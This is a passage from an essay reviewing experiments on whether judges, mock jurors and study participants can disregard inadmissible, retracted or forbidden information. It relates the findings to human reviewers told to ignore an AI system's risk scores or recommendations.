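| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean damages (median) | $808,000 ($700,000) | $2,210,000 ($1,000,000) | 37 and 38 |
| Talk between a plaintiff and his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% | 45 and 24 |
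| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% | 55 and 35 |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a deal | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months | 12 and 13 |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean damages (median) | $778,000 ($500,000) | $685,000 ($400,000) | 43 and 61 |
| What a police search found | Held the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% | 46 and 47 |
| Confession after a refused request for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% | 51 and 53 |

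The settlement case is the closest to an AI risk score, because judges had to ignore one number and produce another of the same kind. A company's delivery truck had hit a 31-year-old teacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set the damages. The judge had earlier hosted settlement talks where, depending on the version of the case, the teacher's lawyer demanded $175,000, demanded $10 million, or named no figure. The materials reminded judges that settlement talks are not admissible at trial.

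The low demand cut the mean award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it. Those means overstate the change in a typical award, since a few huge awards can move them a long way. Even the two never-exposed groups, who read almost identical cases, had means nearly $600,000 apart. The median fell by a sixth with the low demand and rose by a little over 40% with the high one. But low, middling and high awards all moved towards the demand, and both shifts were much too consistent to be due to chance. The demands anchored these experienced judges even though they had just read a reminder of the rule.

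In five of the cases, the judges themselves first decided whether the information was admissible, so those who excluded it had in effect told themselves to disregard it.

One of these was a contract dispute in which a freelance consultant claimed that the owner of a film studio had promised him a producer's credit over breakfast. The owner was in a coma, and a waitress thought she had overheard them discuss it. Judges in the exposed group also read part of a taped conversation in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the 24 judges who ruled that the conversation was privileged (confidential between lawyer and client), 7 (29%) found for the consultant, compared with 25 of the 45 (56%) who did not know about the tape. Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from such a case.

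Another case concerned a student who was accused of sexual assault at a party and said that the woman had consented. He wanted witnesses to testify that she had a reputation for casual sex when drunk, which Arizona law excludes. Judges who excluded this testimony still convicted less than half as often as judges who never saw it. An earlier version of the case, given to other judges, had shown no such drop, because few judges convicted even without seeing the testimony (4 of 33). But in that version, judges who had read about the woman's past were more confident in their acquittals, so the information influenced them in a way that their verdicts didn't show, as in the mock-jury experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

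### A small effect inside a narrow range

Only 28 federal judges considered the sentencing case, but the result is unusually clear. In the case, a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use anything he told them against him. He then revealed that he had helped a cousin make the drug, and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it out for them. The prosecutor broke the promise and cited these admissions in asking for a longer sentence.

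Thirteen of the 15 judges who saw this request refused it, which left them a range of 78 to 97 months under the federal guidelines. Of the 13 judges who never saw the information, 12 chose 78 months and one, whom the researchers left out of the analysis, gave a shorter sentence. Only 6 of the 13 judges who refused the request chose 78 months, and the average sentence among all who refused was 85.9 months.

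If the judges had granted the request, the range would have started at 151 months. Assuming they would again have picked the minimum, the information would have added 73 months if used, and it added about 8 when excluded, so 11% of its influence remained. But the guidelines allowed judges who refused the request to add at most 19 months, and the information added about two-fifths of that. The limit on the sentence probably did more to protect the defendant than the judges' efforts to ignore what he had said. Wistrich and colleagues likewise credit guidelines with confining this kind of influence.

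The result for old convictions is weaker. In this case, a defective machine had cost a mechanic the use of an arm, and the manufacturer wanted the judge to know that the mechanic had once been convicted of swindling elderly people out of their savings. Judges who saw his record and excluded it awarded 12% less on average than judges who never saw it. If the record had no effect, a gap that size would still occur about one time in thirteen. But a single $10 million award narrowed the gap by raising the average among judges who saw the record, which would otherwise have been about $530,000. The experiment doesn't establish whether the judges ignored the record.

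### The judges who dropped out of the comparison

The contract and sexual-assault results share a flaw because the table leaves out judges who admitted the disputed evidence. These were a third of the judges who heard about the tape and 13 of the 48 who read the sexual history. Random assignment made the two original groups in each experiment alike, but removing judges from only one group can make them differ. For example, the judges who excluded the tape may have been less sympathetic to the consultant to begin with.

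Differences between the judges can't explain all of either gap. Suppose the judges who excluded the tape had disregarded it completely, so that 29.2% was how often judges of that type favour the consultant. Two thirds of the never-exposed group should be of the same type. For 55.6% of the whole group to find for him, the remaining third would have had to do so 108% of the time. The same calculation for the sexual history gives 127%. The groups were small, so chance could still account for some of each gap.

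This problem barely affects the settlement and confession cases. No judge had to rule on the settlement demand, and 53 of 54 judges excluded the confession. In the sentencing case, no judge who hadn't seen the inadmissible information gave a sentence above 78 months, so no subset of those judges could have averaged 85.9 months.

It is harder to tell how much excluding the item reduced its influence. Apart from Landsman and Rakos's experiment, none had a randomly chosen group of judges who were free to use the item. The judges who admitted it are an unreliable substitute. They chose to admit it, probably because they thought it important, and there were so few of them that one different vote would change the result noticeably. Three of the 12 who admitted the tape found for the consultant, and one of the 13 who admitted the sexual history convicted. With those figures, the formula gives a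 remaining influence of 86% for the tape and 70% for the sexual history, which would suggest that exclusion achieved rather little. The experiments establish that judges often failed to disregard what they had excluded, but they don't provide a reliable figure for how badly the judges failed.

### Two things the judges did ignore

In the search case, a police officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to issue a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that he had already searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. They had to decide whether he had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for the search, based on what he knew beforehand. The judges who knew about the drugs and the gun were barely more likely to find probable cause, even though people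 who know how something turned out usually overestimate how predictable it was (*hindsight bias*).

The confession case was an armed robbery with thin evidence. The police had found a similar car with a similar number plate, and a shop assistant thought the suspect sounded like the robber. In the version with the confession, the suspect asked twice for a lawyer, but the police kept questioning him and he confessed two hours later. He described where the robber dropped his mask and gun, which the police had not told him. Judges who excluded the confession convicted about as often as judges who had never seen it.

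These experiments had around 50 judges in each group, so they could miss sizeable differences. Wistrich and colleagues calculated that the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only 57% for 20 points and 21% for 10. The confession experiment was slightly more sensitive, but within the usual margin of error its results are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall in convictions to an 18-point rise.

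Even so, the confession result is impressive, because a detailed and accurate confession would presumably have convinced most judges who were free to use it. If 90% would then have convicted, the 3-point difference means that 4% of the confession's influence remained, and an 18-point rise would mean that about 25% did. Both figures are far below the rough ones for the tape and the sexual history.

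Wistrich and colleagues suggest that these two items differed from the others because judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. Rulings on searches and guilty verdicts often go to appeal, whereas acquittals and damages for pain are hard to overturn. Both items also involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that this explains the results, since judges take the confidentiality of legal advice seriously too. The appeal explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results and did not vary whether the judges expected a review. The judges were also answering an anonymous questionnaire that no higher court would read, so the explanation only works if judges take this care out of habit.

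They also suggest that judges use rules of thumb when ruling on the search. A judge who has heard many officers say that they smelled drugs may have a settled view of whether that is enough to justify a search. She can apply that view without estimating how likely it was that drugs were there, so knowing that they were there makes no difference to her ruling.

Later work supports something like this. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. The judges again made similar rulings whether or not they knew what the search had found, so the first result is much less likely to have been caused by small groups. But knowing the outcome did distort their estimates of how likely the search was to succeed. In Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment, deliberating mock jurors likewise changed their verdicts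 after an instruction but not their private beliefs.

If so, judges should do worse when the law asks them for the estimate that hindsight distorts. In negligence cases, the judge has to decide whether a person could have foreseen the harm. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which judges had no settled rule that let them avoid this question. Those who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

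What a search turns up can still affect judges' rulings, though. Vidmar describes two experiments by Larry Heuer and colleagues, with 70 appeals judges and 75 trial judges, about an airline passenger whose luggage security officers had searched. Whether judges upheld his conviction depended partly on whether the officers had found a weapon or marijuana. Nobody had told the judges to ignore the find, and some may have thought that a weapon helped to justify the search.

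The confession result needs a different explanation, because judges can't weigh the evidence in a robbery trial by rule of thumb. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have known the confession was influencing them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. Getting that adjustment right would take as much luck as skill, since a judge who demands too much proof overcorrects.

Judges may also find it harder to disregard evidence that favors the defendant than evidence of guilt. A judge needs proof to convict, so she can set aside an inadmissible confession and check whether the remaining evidence is enough. She needs only a reasonable doubt to acquit, and it is hard to stop having a doubt because its source was inadmissible. This would explain why judges ignored the confession but not the sexual history. It would also fit the results of Thompson and colleagues, whose mock jurors were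 swayed by forbidden evidence of innocence but not detectably by forbidden evidence of guilt. This explanation is a guess, and it fits the sentencing case only because the defendant's guilt was already settled and the judges no longer had to decide whether anything had been proved.

### Judges outside the American experiments

Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, tested 105 Dutch criminal judges with two versions of a ten-page file on a street assault. Both versions contained the same evidence against the suspect, but they differed in details with no legal bearing on his guilt. In the harsher version, the victim's injuries were permanent, and the suspect was a psychopath with a longer criminal record and a less trustworthy face. The evidence in his favour also came later in the file. The conviction rate was 62% with the harsher version and 32%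 with the milder one.

This study did not test whether judges can disregard information when told to, because nobody told them to ignore the details and no group read a file without them. The versions also differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. The study does offer evidence about what judges do after forming an impression, because Rassin let them order further investigations from a list. Of those who read the harsher version, 95% wanted the victim's and his girlfriend's clothes tested for the suspect's DNA, compared with 66% of those who read the milder one. Only 33% wanted to check whether the police had questioned the suspect properly, compared with 56%.

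A probation officer who has seen "high risk" might likewise make different phone calls, and an order to ignore the score would come too late to change the information those calls had added to her file. Her written reasons might not reveal the score's influence. Bownds (2017) summarises an experiment in which judges decided an appeal in an international tribunal case. The researchers varied the precedent, which was weak in both versions, and the defendant's nationality, background and attitude. The defendant's characteristics affected how many judges upheld the conviction, but the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. They may have been hiding the influence or not have noticed it, and a reader of the reasons could not tell which.

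Judges do resist some influences that people expect to sway them. Hornuf and Klöhn (2018), in *Do judges hate speculators?*, asked 123 German lawyers and 247 law students whether judges would be biased against financial speculators. The respondents clearly predicted bias, but an experiment with 185 judges found none. *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reports 25 experiments with more than 2,200 judges, in which a judge's politics had little or no effect on decisions in invented cases. A judge can learn over a career to guard against long-standing attitudes like these. A settlement demand or a taped conversation is harder to disregard because it is new, and often good, information about the case at hand.

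### Experience and real cases

Wistrich and colleagues checked in most of their cases whether more experienced judges were better at disregarding inadmissible information. They found no reliable sign of this, though with groups this small they could have missed a moderate benefit. One likely reason is that judges get no feedback on how well they disregard information. A judge can learn that an appeals court disagreed with her ruling, but she never finds out what she would have awarded if she had not heard the settlement demand. Similarly, an officer who has overridden a thousand risk scores never finds out what he would have decided without seeing them.

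The experiments cannot settle whether judges are better than laypeople at disregarding inadmissible information, because only Landsman and Rakos gave both groups the same case. The limits of simulated trials also apply to judges. Vidmar warns that a short written case may exaggerate the influence of an inadmissible item. It may also exaggerate how well judges disregard such items, since acquitting a fictional defendant on principle has no real consequences.

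There is one hint from real trials that inadmissible information affects judges' decisions. When researchers ask judges how they would have decided cases that juries heard, judge and jury agree about 80% of the time, and in criminal cases where they disagree, the judge is more inclined to convict. Vidmar lists several possible reasons, including that judges and juries may differ in how strictly they interpret reasonable doubt, and that the judge often knows about the defendant's criminal record when the jury does not.

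Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, say that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real decisions inadmissible information changes. They also say that research on judges probably focuses too much on their failings.

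## Laboratory evidence on whether people cannot ignore information or choose not to

Forbidden information influenced many of the jurors and judges in these experiments, but their decisions do not show why. They may have tried to ignore it and failed, or they may have thought it true and useful and seen no good reason to decide without it. When an organisation withdraws an AI recommendation, a good explanation might persuade reviewers who are unwilling to ignore it, but won't much help those who try to disregard the recommendation and can't.

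### The case that people cannot

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the first explanation in a 1994 review, under the name *mental contamination*. Wistrich and colleagues relay their definition as thinking that a person is unaware of or cannot control, and that leads her to a judgement she does not want. Wilson and Brekke argued that she can correct such a judgement only if she notices that something is biasing her, wants to correct for it, knows the direction and size of the bias, and has enough control over her judgement to adjust it.

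The probation officer who has to ignore "high risk" could fail at any of these points. She may not notice that the score has made her stricter. If she does, she still has to guess how much stricter, and she can't check her guess against anything in the file. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of earlier experiments with seemingly contradictory results. Making people more aware of a bias removed it in some experiments, but in others people adjusted too little. We would expect these mixed results if awareness is necessary but not enough to correct a bias.

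Wanting to correct is one of the four conditions, so this account allows that some people use forbidden information on purpose. The dispute is over how often this happens, and how often people want to ignore the information but fail.

Much of the evidence that people fail to ignore information even when they try comes from research on hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave Israeli students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read only the account and estimated the probability of four possible endings, such as a British victory. Others also read a sentence saying which ending had occurred. Fischhoff gave different endings to different groups, so most of these students read a false one. On average, students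 who read that an ending had occurred rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely than students who read no ending.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the endings but asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. This was an instruction to disregard the endings, and it closely matches the never-exposed standard. Their estimates were still 9.2 points above those of students who never read an ending, so 85% of the effect remained. The comparison is rough because the groups came from different classes and the results varied widely between the accounts. For the Gurka war, the gap was only about one point, which he attributed to chance. For two accounts of patients in therapy, it was 13 to 14 points, larger than the 9 to 12 points among students free to use the ending.

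Fischhoff concluded that the students either did not realise the ending had changed their view or could not undo the change. He suggested that people who hear an outcome immediately merge it with everything else they know about the event, so naturally that they don't notice. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, still attributes the bias to people's failure to see how much an event has changed their perception.

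He also described a study in which students estimated the probabilities of various events happening on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

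FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the ending. They tested 890 participants and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias, so the failures cast more doubt on the exact size of Fischhoff's effect than on its existence.

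A belief can also outlast the evidence that produced it, which psychologists call *belief perseverance*. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then admitted to having fixed the results in advance. Students told they had done well still expected to do better at a real version of the task than those told they had done badly.

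Wistrich and colleagues trace much of this to explanations the students had invented in the meantime. One student who was told she had done well decided that her talent came from enjoying the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. Learning that the score was fake gave her no reason to doubt that she enjoyed Plath, so she still had a reason to believe she was talented. The probation officer could likewise see "high risk" and think of the suspect's debts and unreliable friends, and he will still have both after she learns that the software swapped its formulas.

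In the gossip experiment described earlier, 45% of the effect remained even after the speaker said she had been thinking of someone else. The students had little reason to keep using gossip about the wrong person, unless they doubted the correction.

Belief perseverance can sometimes be reversed, though. Ross and colleagues found that students generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves once the researchers explained how such beliefs persist. An ordinary correction had told them that the score was worthless, but not that their own explanations for it might keep influencing them. At least some of the earlier failure to correct themselves therefore came from lacking knowledge that someone else could provide.

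A similar problem arises when people read a report that is later retracted. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named this the *continued influence effect* in 1994, after experiments with a story about a warehouse fire. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated one of these experiments online with 44 French speakers, who read the story as 15 short messages. Of these, 21 read in the sixth message that a closet had reportedly held oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the thirteenth that it had actually been empty. The other 23 learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about the paint or gas.

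Everyone then answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, by dividing ten points among four possible answers. Readers of the retracted report gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted it, compared with 15.8 among the others. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. The gap in points was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true gap could be anything from trivial to very large. No group read the report without the correction, so remaining influence cannot be calculated. In experiments with such a group, a correction typically removes at most half of the references to the false report.

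People can remember a correction and still reason from the information it corrected. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that reading a detailed warning about this effect beforehand reduced it but did not eliminate it. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the false report as much after an immediate correction as after a later one. They relied on it less when the story supplied another cause for the fire. Without another cause, a reader who has ruled out the paint and gas has no explanation for the explosions and may fall back on the original one.

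Wistrich and colleagues connect such results to a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. If Spinoza was right, a reviewer believes the AI's recommendation at least briefly when she reads it, and she may have started to interpret the rest of the file in light of it before she is told to ignore it.

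But the fire experiments are weaker evidence that people cannot ignore information than they seem. A reader may reasonably wonder whether the first police report was right and the second one wrong, and so be weighing two conflicting reports. Laurent and colleagues also discuss experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the comparison group had not read the original report but did read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas. This group referred to these materials as often as people who had read both. Either the correction had worked, or naming the materials was enough to make people think of them.

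### The case that people choose to

Another reading of this research is that most participants never tried to ignore the information. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people can generally ignore information but often don't want to, because they think using it will make their answers more accurate. They tested this in four studies.

The first study adapted Fischhoff's hindsight task. In the usual version, people who know the correct answer to a multiple-choice question overestimate how many others would choose it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked participants whether using the correct answer would make their estimates more accurate, and about 70% thought it would. The second study used a task from economics, in which people who know a company's actual earnings judge what less informed people would have forecast. Again, about 70% thought that knowing the actual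 earnings would help.

Participants had good reason to use the information. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a participant has no idea which is right. She might guess that half of other people would choose each. When she learns the correct answer, she should raise her estimate for it, because some of those people will have known it, though she may raise it too far. These two studies therefore show that researchers and participants often disagree about what participants should ignore. They do not show that participants could have ignored the information, since people who believe it is useful may also be influenced by it in other ways.

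The third study came closer to testing whether people are able to ignore information. Participants had to predict how another person would answer a multiple-choice question. Dietvorst and Simonsohn first asked them whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, then randomly chose who would see it. Seeing it raised the predictions of people who had said they would use it. The researchers found no hindsight bias among people who had said they would not.

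Because participants stated their intentions before they saw the answer, they could not have made them up afterwards to justify their predictions. The random choice also gave each kind of participant its own never-exposed group. But the intentions were not randomly assigned, so people who decline to use an answer may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they think about what others know. Those who declined had also just told the researchers what they meant to do, so they were better prepared than a juror who unexpectedly hears a witness say something inadmissible. If only about 30% declined, as the earlier studies suggest, a modest bias would have been harder to detect in that smaller group.

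The fourth study tried to change what people wanted, using the murder case from Kassin and Sommers's 1997 experiment. A man was accused of killing his estranged wife and a male neighbour, and the evidence was weak apart from a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself. The 1997 experiment had 81 mock jurors, about 20 in each of four groups. Jurors ignored the call when the judge excluded it as inaudible (24% convicted), but not when the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant (55%).

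This pattern makes sense if jurors care more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rules. A clear tape recorded without a warrant still suggests that the man is a killer, unlike an inaudible one. In a later wiretap experiment, *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, Sommers and Kassin again found that jurors' compliance was consistent with a desire to reach a just verdict. They also proposed that people who enjoy thinking hard would comply more selectively and sometimes overcorrect.

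The difference between 24% and 55% is about six people in the 1997 experiment. Dietvorst and Simonsohn found the same pattern with 571 participants. The wish to use the call also statistically accounted for the difference between the two reasons. In one version, the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without warrants, and guilty votes fell. *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, adds that the more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to disregard the call.

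This is the best evidence that people choose not to ignore information, because the researchers controlled the explanation jurors received and it gave them no reason to doubt the taped confession. If jurors had been unable to disregard the confession, an explanation about warrants should not have helped them do so.

Still, a fall in guilty votes doesn't show that jurors fully disregarded the evidence. The mock-jury experiments showed that verdicts can return most of the way to the level among jurors who never heard the evidence, while certainty of guilt stays high. A juror may also acquit because she disapproves of the police search or wants to discourage such searches, in which case we would learn little from her verdict about whether she had ignored the call.

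Dietvorst and Simonsohn present their results as an alternative to the popular idea that information affects people unwillingly and unconsciously. That idea still seems to fit some influences. The figure of 558 degrees raised people's estimates of San Francisco's temperature, though nobody can have thought it was useful information. Thompson and colleagues also found that mock jurors swayed by forbidden evidence of innocence thought it had not influenced them, which suggests that they did not use it on purpose.

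People can also have motives other than accuracy. Fischhoff remarked that it is flattering to believe one would have known all along how an event would end. A participant who wants to believe this might use the outcome without deciding that it would improve her answer, and explaining why she should ignore it might have no effect on that motive.

### Direct and indirect influence

Kassin and Sommers also found that the tape changed how jurors interpreted the evidence that came after it, which complicates the argument. Forbidden information can therefore influence a decision *directly*, when the person counts it as a reason for her decision, and *indirectly*, when it changes how she interprets the other evidence.

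Wistrich and colleagues illustrate indirect influence with an experiment that Solomon Asch published in 1946. Asch read people six adjectives describing somebody. When the list began with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ended with "envious", people pictured an able person with some faults. When he reversed the order, they pictured a troubled person whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. People took "impulsive" as a good quality in one order and a bad quality in the other. A person could forget the first adjective and still keep the meaning it had given to "impulsive".

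Fischhoff asked his students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in an account was to the way the event ended. One fact was that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Its average rating was 5.8 among students who read that the British had won, 4.3 among those who read no ending and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkas had won. Telling students to ignore the ending did not remove such differences. Fischhoff compared 184 average ratings from students told to ignore an ending with those from students free to use it. In 128 cases, both differed in the same direction from the ratings of students who read no ending, compared with about 92 expected by chance.

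An invented example shows how large indirect influence can become. A reviewer deciding whether an application is genuine starts at even odds. She sees the AI's verdict, "genuine", and then her manager tells her to ignore it. She complies by giving the verdict itself no weight. The file contains five other items, each as likely to appear in a fraudulent application as in a genuine one. But the verdict has affected how she reads them, and she takes each to favour "genuine" by 1.3 to 1. Treating the items as independent, she multiplies the five ratios and gets odds of about 3.7 to 1 that the application is genuine. That is a probability of 79%, when it should still be 50%.

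Suppose another reviewer sees the same verdict and may use it freely. She believes the AI is right 80% of the time, so she counts its verdict as 4 to 1 in favour. If the verdict also affects her reading of the five items in the same way, she ends at about 15 to 1, or 94%. The verdict has then moved her by 44 points and the first reviewer by 29, so about two thirds of its influence remained even though the first reviewer gave it no weight as a reason. The first reviewer's mistake on any single item is small enough for a colleague to overlook.

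The figure of 1.3 is made up, and real files may leave less room for interpretation. Thompson and colleagues found that forbidden evidence did not change how strong jurors thought the admissible evidence was. The conflict with Kassin and Sommers may come from the materials, since jurors can fit almost anything into the story a confession gives them, while a date on a form has only one reading. On present evidence, indirect influence is a real possibility, but probably not at full strength in every file.

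The influence of information people were told to ignore can also spread from one person to another. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence*, Carretta and Moreland (1983) had 270 students in six-person juries judge a murder trial before and after discussing it. Forbidden wiretap evidence biased both their reactions to the defendant and their behaviour in the discussion. Part of its effect on their reactions worked through that behaviour, so the researchers hoped that deliberation could help jurors control the bias. The effects were similar whether the prosecution's other evidence was strong or weak. Colleagues reviewing a file together could influence each other in the same way without anyone mentioning the AI.

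The distinction helps explain why different experiments have supported the two accounts, because people can choose not to count something as a reason much more easily than they can choose how an ambiguous fact strikes them. In Dietvorst and Simonsohn's third study, participants saw one answer and made one prediction. They had no file to read afterwards, so the answer had little chance to affect how they interpreted other information, and those who did not want to use it could leave it out. Ross's students had time to build theories about themselves, and Fischhoff's had a page of facts to reinterpret.

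### What each account predicts for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer believes that an AI system is right nine times in ten, and her manager tells her to ignore its recommendation on one file without saying why. Both accounts predict that the recommendation will influence her, either because she chooses to use it, expecting a worse decision without it, or because she tries to ignore it and fails. An experiment that showed only that an accurate AI still influenced reviewers would therefore not distinguish between the two accounts.

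The two accounts make different predictions once she accepts a reason for ignoring the recommendation. Suppose the manager convinces her that the system uses people's neighbourhoods unfairly, though it is as accurate as she thought. If her earlier reliance was a choice, the recommendation's influence should disappear or nearly disappear. If it was contamination, some influence will remain even though she agrees with the manager, mostly in files with a lot of ambiguous material. She could also overcorrect if she overestimates how much the recommendation affected her. Telling her that the system is broken is less useful for distinguishing the accounts, because it changes both what she wants and what she believes.

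If a reviewer deliberately uses a recommendation she was told to ignore, its influence should increase with how accurate she thinks it is, and a recommendation she considers random should have no effect. If it instead anchors her judgment or changes how she interprets the case without her realizing it, even a recommendation she considers random could influence her. A reviewer who used the recommendation on purpose could also admit this in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas one who was influenced without realizing it would sincerely deny it.

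A good test would give all the reviewers the same files and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would never see the AI's recommendations, one would be free to use them, one would be told to ignore them without being given a reason, and one would be told to ignore them for a reason that doesn't cast doubt on the AI's accuracy. Instead of giving the last group a reason, researchers could pay them to comply, as Engel and colleagues have tried. The reviewers would decide each case and rate each item in the file, as Fischhoff's students did. The researchers would need to check that the last group accepted the reason, because reviewers who didn't might still be choosing to use the recommendations.

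If that group matched the never-exposed group on both decisions and ratings, the reviewers would have failed earlier mostly because they were unwilling to disregard the recommendation. If only the decisions matched, the AI would have changed the reviewers' views, but they would be choosing not to act on them. If neither matched, persuading reviewers to disregard the recommendation would not be enough.

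The existing experiments suggest that people sometimes choose not to ignore information and sometimes may be unable to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's fourth study is strong evidence that many people who fail to disregard information could do much better if they saw a reason to. But it does not explain why students kept believing in a talent after learning that the score was fake, or why jurors were wrong about what had influenced them. A manager who gives reviewers a convincing reason to ignore a recommendation can therefore expect less direct use of it, but has much weaker grounds for assuming that they read the file as if they had never seen the recommendation.

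## Trials of ways to help people disregard what they have seen

Researchers have tested several additions to the plain instruction to disregard, nearly always on mock jurors. Some are meant to make people more willing to comply, such as explaining why they should not use the evidence or paying them to ignore it. Others are meant to help people who are already willing, such as warning them that the task is hard or asking them to imagine the case from the other side. If people failed only because they were unwilling, a good reason or a payment should be enough.

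### Giving a reason

Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors ignored a recording that the judge called inaudible, but courts often have to exclude evidence for reasons that don't make it less convincing. In 1995 Kerri Pickel tested whether explaining the law would help jurors disregard such evidence. College students listened to an audiotape of a theft trial in which a witness revealed either an earlier conviction or some hearsay. The judge admitted this testimony, excluded it, or excluded it and explained the legal basis. A fourth group never heard it. The explanation did not help with the hearsay, and it made matters worse with the conviction. A further experiment suggested that the results differed because people already had different views about how fair it was to use each kind of evidence. A juror who thinks it is fair to consider a past conviction may respond to the explanation by arguing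 against it. Hougham relays Kassin and Sommers's caution that Pickel tested the two kinds of evidence in separate experiments, so something else may explain part of the difference.

Legal reasons can persuade people to disregard evidence. Dietvorst and Simonsohn reduced guilty votes by explaining what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants. Their explanation gave jurors a consequence to care about, which stating the rule may not do. This could be one reason for the conflicting results. If so, a manager would do better to tell reviewers what happens to applicants when they use a score than to cite the policy that forbids it.

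### Arousing suspicion

Another remedy is to make people wonder why someone introduced the information. People who suspect a hidden motive consider several explanations and are slower to take the information at face value. This approach should also provoke less reactance than an order to disregard the information, because people aren't forbidden to use it.

Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson published two studies of this remedy in 1997. In one, mock jurors read incriminating news coverage and an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the motives of the press. The other, as Hougham describes it, used hearsay testimony and four groups. One group never heard the testimony, one heard it without objection, and two heard the judge exclude it. For one of those two, the defence lawyer first accused the prosecutor of knowingly asking an improper question, and the judge added that lawyers sometimes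 introduce inadmissible evidence to manipulate a jury. The jurors made suspicious in this way reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard the testimony.

This is one of the best results for any remedy, but the suspicious jurors also rated the hearsay as less true than the other exposed groups did, so they had at least partly discounted it. That is fine for hearsay, which may well be false. But if an AI score is accurate and the objection is to its fairness, suspicion would work only by making reviewers believe something untrue about the score. In court, according to Sandberg and colleagues, the remark that raises suspicion has to come from a lawyer, because a judge who questioned either side's motives would give that side grounds for an appeal.

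Hougham tested a more general version on people who had reported for jury service but were not needed. They read a murder case in which an expert matched a hair found on the victim to the defendant. Before the trial, the judge gave no warning, a plain warning that some evidence might be inadmissible, or a warning meant to arouse suspicion about why lawyers introduce evidence. Verdicts did not differ between the three groups, but most people acquitted regardless of the warning, which left little room for a difference. The study also had no comparison group that read the case without the hair evidence.

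Her other measures are more useful. Suspicious participants rated the hair expert no lower, but they trusted the prosecutor less and found the rest of the evidence less convincing, although nobody had told them to ignore it. A reviewer who hears that a vendor tuned its scores to impress customers might likewise start to distrust the sound parts of a file. When she asked suspicious participants an open question about the evidence against the defendant, 3 of 16 mentioned the hair if the judge had excluded it as unreliable, compared with 9 of 16 if he had excluded it on legal grounds and 14 of 16 if nobody had objected. Groups of 16 are too small to be sure, but suspicion may mainly help people disregard evidence they already have reason to doubt.

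### Warning people early

The psychologist Yaacov Schul suggested in 1992 that people fail to disregard information because they combine each new item with the others as soon as they hear it. If they knew in advance that some items might be invalid, they might keep the items separate until the end. He gave participants eight pieces of information about a fictional person and told them afterwards which ones to ignore. An early warning helped only when a bizarre description partway through reminded people of it. People who got the warning without the reminder did slightly worse than people who got no warning.

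Many organisations tell staff once, in training, that an AI system can be wrong. Schul's result gives little reason to expect that this warning, without a later reminder, will help someone ignore a particular output months afterwards. According to Hougham's summary, the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found some evidence that warnings before a trial help, but that evidence came from four studies, two of which concerned news coverage.

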